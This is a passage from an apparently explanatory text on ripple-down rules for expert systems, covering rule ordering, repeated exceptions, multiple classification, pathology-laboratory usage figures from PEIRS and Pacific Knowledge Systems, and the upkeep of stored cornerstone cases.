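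Both trees have the same rules and stored cases, and both answer every stored case correctly. They give different answers to a case that neither contains, because in this method the order in which cases arrive sets the priority between two such rules. The engineer might have avoided this by giving the inspection rule a second condition, that the pressure is not above 8 bar, but nothing in the procedure would have prompted the engineer to add it.

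The tree also gives no command at 7 bar with toxic vapour, and this gap will remain until somebody sees such a case and objects. In a laboratory where a pathologist reads each comment before it goes out, the first failure does little harm. The tank's designers can't wait for a leak to find out what is missing, so they would have to invent cases in advance. Richards allows this, but the rules can then be only as complete as the set of cases the designers think of.

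### Repeated knowledge

The most common objection to these trees is that they make people enter the same knowledge several times. In the tank example, the exception about toxic vapour sits under Rule 1. If someone later adds a rule to open the vent when there is a fire nearby, toxic vapour released at 7 bar won't go through the scrubber until somebody notices and repeats the exception under the new rule. If the scrubber is later replaced, both copies will need correcting.

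Richards illustrates a related problem with five animals. A tree that gives one conclusion per case needs five rules to name the frog, leopard, toad, tiger and panther. Such a tree has no place for a single rule about all amphibians, so to also report whether each animal is an amphibian or a mammal, an expert would have to override each of the five rules, making ten in total.

Multiple classification ripple-down rules, a later version of the method, handle such cases. This version drops the branch taken when a rule fails. If a rule holds, the engine tries all its exceptions, and the last rule to hold on each path gives a conclusion. One rule can then name the frog while another classifies it as an amphibian. In Richards' example, this version needs eight rules instead of ten. But if the experts had known from the start that they wanted both answers, the older version would have needed five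 rules and the newer one six. The saving depends on what people ask for later and on the order in which cases arrive.

Allowing several conclusions also means that two of them may conflict. A laboratory report can carry two comments, but a vent can't be both open and closed. Such a conflict comes to light only when a case triggers both conclusions, and an expert then has to write an exception that removes one.

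Never editing a rule can also produce odd definitions. In the newer version of the animal example, an expert has written that an animal with black spots is a leopard. To handle a spotted toad, the expert then adds an exception for animals with short back legs. The rule base now defines a leopard as an animal with black spots and without short back legs. This definition gives the right answers for all five animals, but a zoologist would not define a leopard that way. Learning from such rules, or checking them by reading, is harder than correcting the next error.

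### Figures from pathology laboratories

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* collects the best long-term figures for ripple-down rules, which come from hospitals and laboratories. It is an appendix to a book meant to give potential users direct experience of the method.

The first system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney for about four years from 1991. A registrar in chemical pathology built its rules, which grew from about 200 when it went into service to about 2,000 at the end. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because a new information system couldn't exchange cases with it, not because of any problem with the rules.

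Members of the same group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems (PKS), whose customers write their own rules after a few days' training. The appendix reports that:

- the largest rule base in use has about 16,000 rules, which its users added over years;
- the median time for a pathologist to add a rule is a minute or two;
- for one rule base that reached 3,000 rules in eight years, people spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year;
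- customers have more than 800 rule bases in use, at over 90 sites.

These figures are consistent. Twenty-eight hours plus seven years at no more than 10 hours a year comes to at most 98 hours, or about two minutes for each of the 3,000 rules. The largest rule base is more than twice the size of XCON in 1987 and is still growing by small additions.

However, the figures come from interested parties. Several, including the median time, come from the company's website, and the appendix discloses that Compton has a small shareholding in PKS. In all but one of the industrial applications the appendix lists, a key person who promoted the method had already worked with it. This may mean only that people need to see the method to believe in it, as the appendix suggests, but it may also mean that the method's users have mostly been skilled and enthusiastic, and that a typical maintenance team would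 do less well.

The two minutes a pathologist takes to add a rule do not show that DEC could have made XCON's 3,100 changes a year in about 100 hours. That time covers only selecting a feature on the screen, after the pathologist has found the one that matters. The rule then produces a comment on a report, whereas XCON's rules built a configuration step by step. Each step changed the facts that later rules tested, so a correction could affect everything that followed.

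The company Erudine had a problem closer to DEC's. It used the same approach to rebuild old software, with analysts writing rules until the new system reproduced the old one's output case by case. Some outputs were so complex that constructing the right one was a major task in itself, separate from choosing the conditions. The appendix attributes Erudine's later closure to large unpaid debts, and mentions the difficulty with complex outputs only as a speculative cause.

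The time it takes to add a rule also doesn't measure how many rules are wrong. The method finds an error only when someone looks at a case and objects. At St Vincent's, a pathologist looked at every comment. Across PKS's customers, according to the appendix, more than 80% of patient-specific reports now go out without human validation. Users can choose how much to check, and automatic release is a large part of what makes such a system worth buying. But a wrong comment in one of these unchecked reports leads to a correction only if a doctor who receives the report complains.

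### Maintaining the stored cases

Menzies points out that whatever people use to maintain a rule base is itself knowledge, so it too can go out of date. He calls this the recursive maintenance problem and finds that most research on maintenance ignores it.

In ripple-down rules, the cornerstone cases can become outdated. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new test method and the normal range for a hormone shifts. Some of the stored cases now have the wrong conclusion, but the system still checks new rules against them. An expert adding a rule must then distinguish today's patient from an old one who should now get the same comment. The expert can do this by picking an irrelevant difference, which then becomes a condition in the rule base.

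Declared interfaces and preferences between methods need the same care. If someone replaces the tank's pressure gauge with one that reports in kilopascals, the declaration "one reading in bar" becomes wrong, and a maintainer who trusts it will write a faulty rule.

Menzies also cites Catlett's finding, from machine learning experiments, that improving a set of rules as experience accumulates can require large-scale reorganisation, which small local exceptions can't achieve. A team that has added exceptions for years may reach a point where it would be less work to rewrite the rules from the accumulated cases. The cases would be useful for this, provided someone has kept their conclusions up to date.
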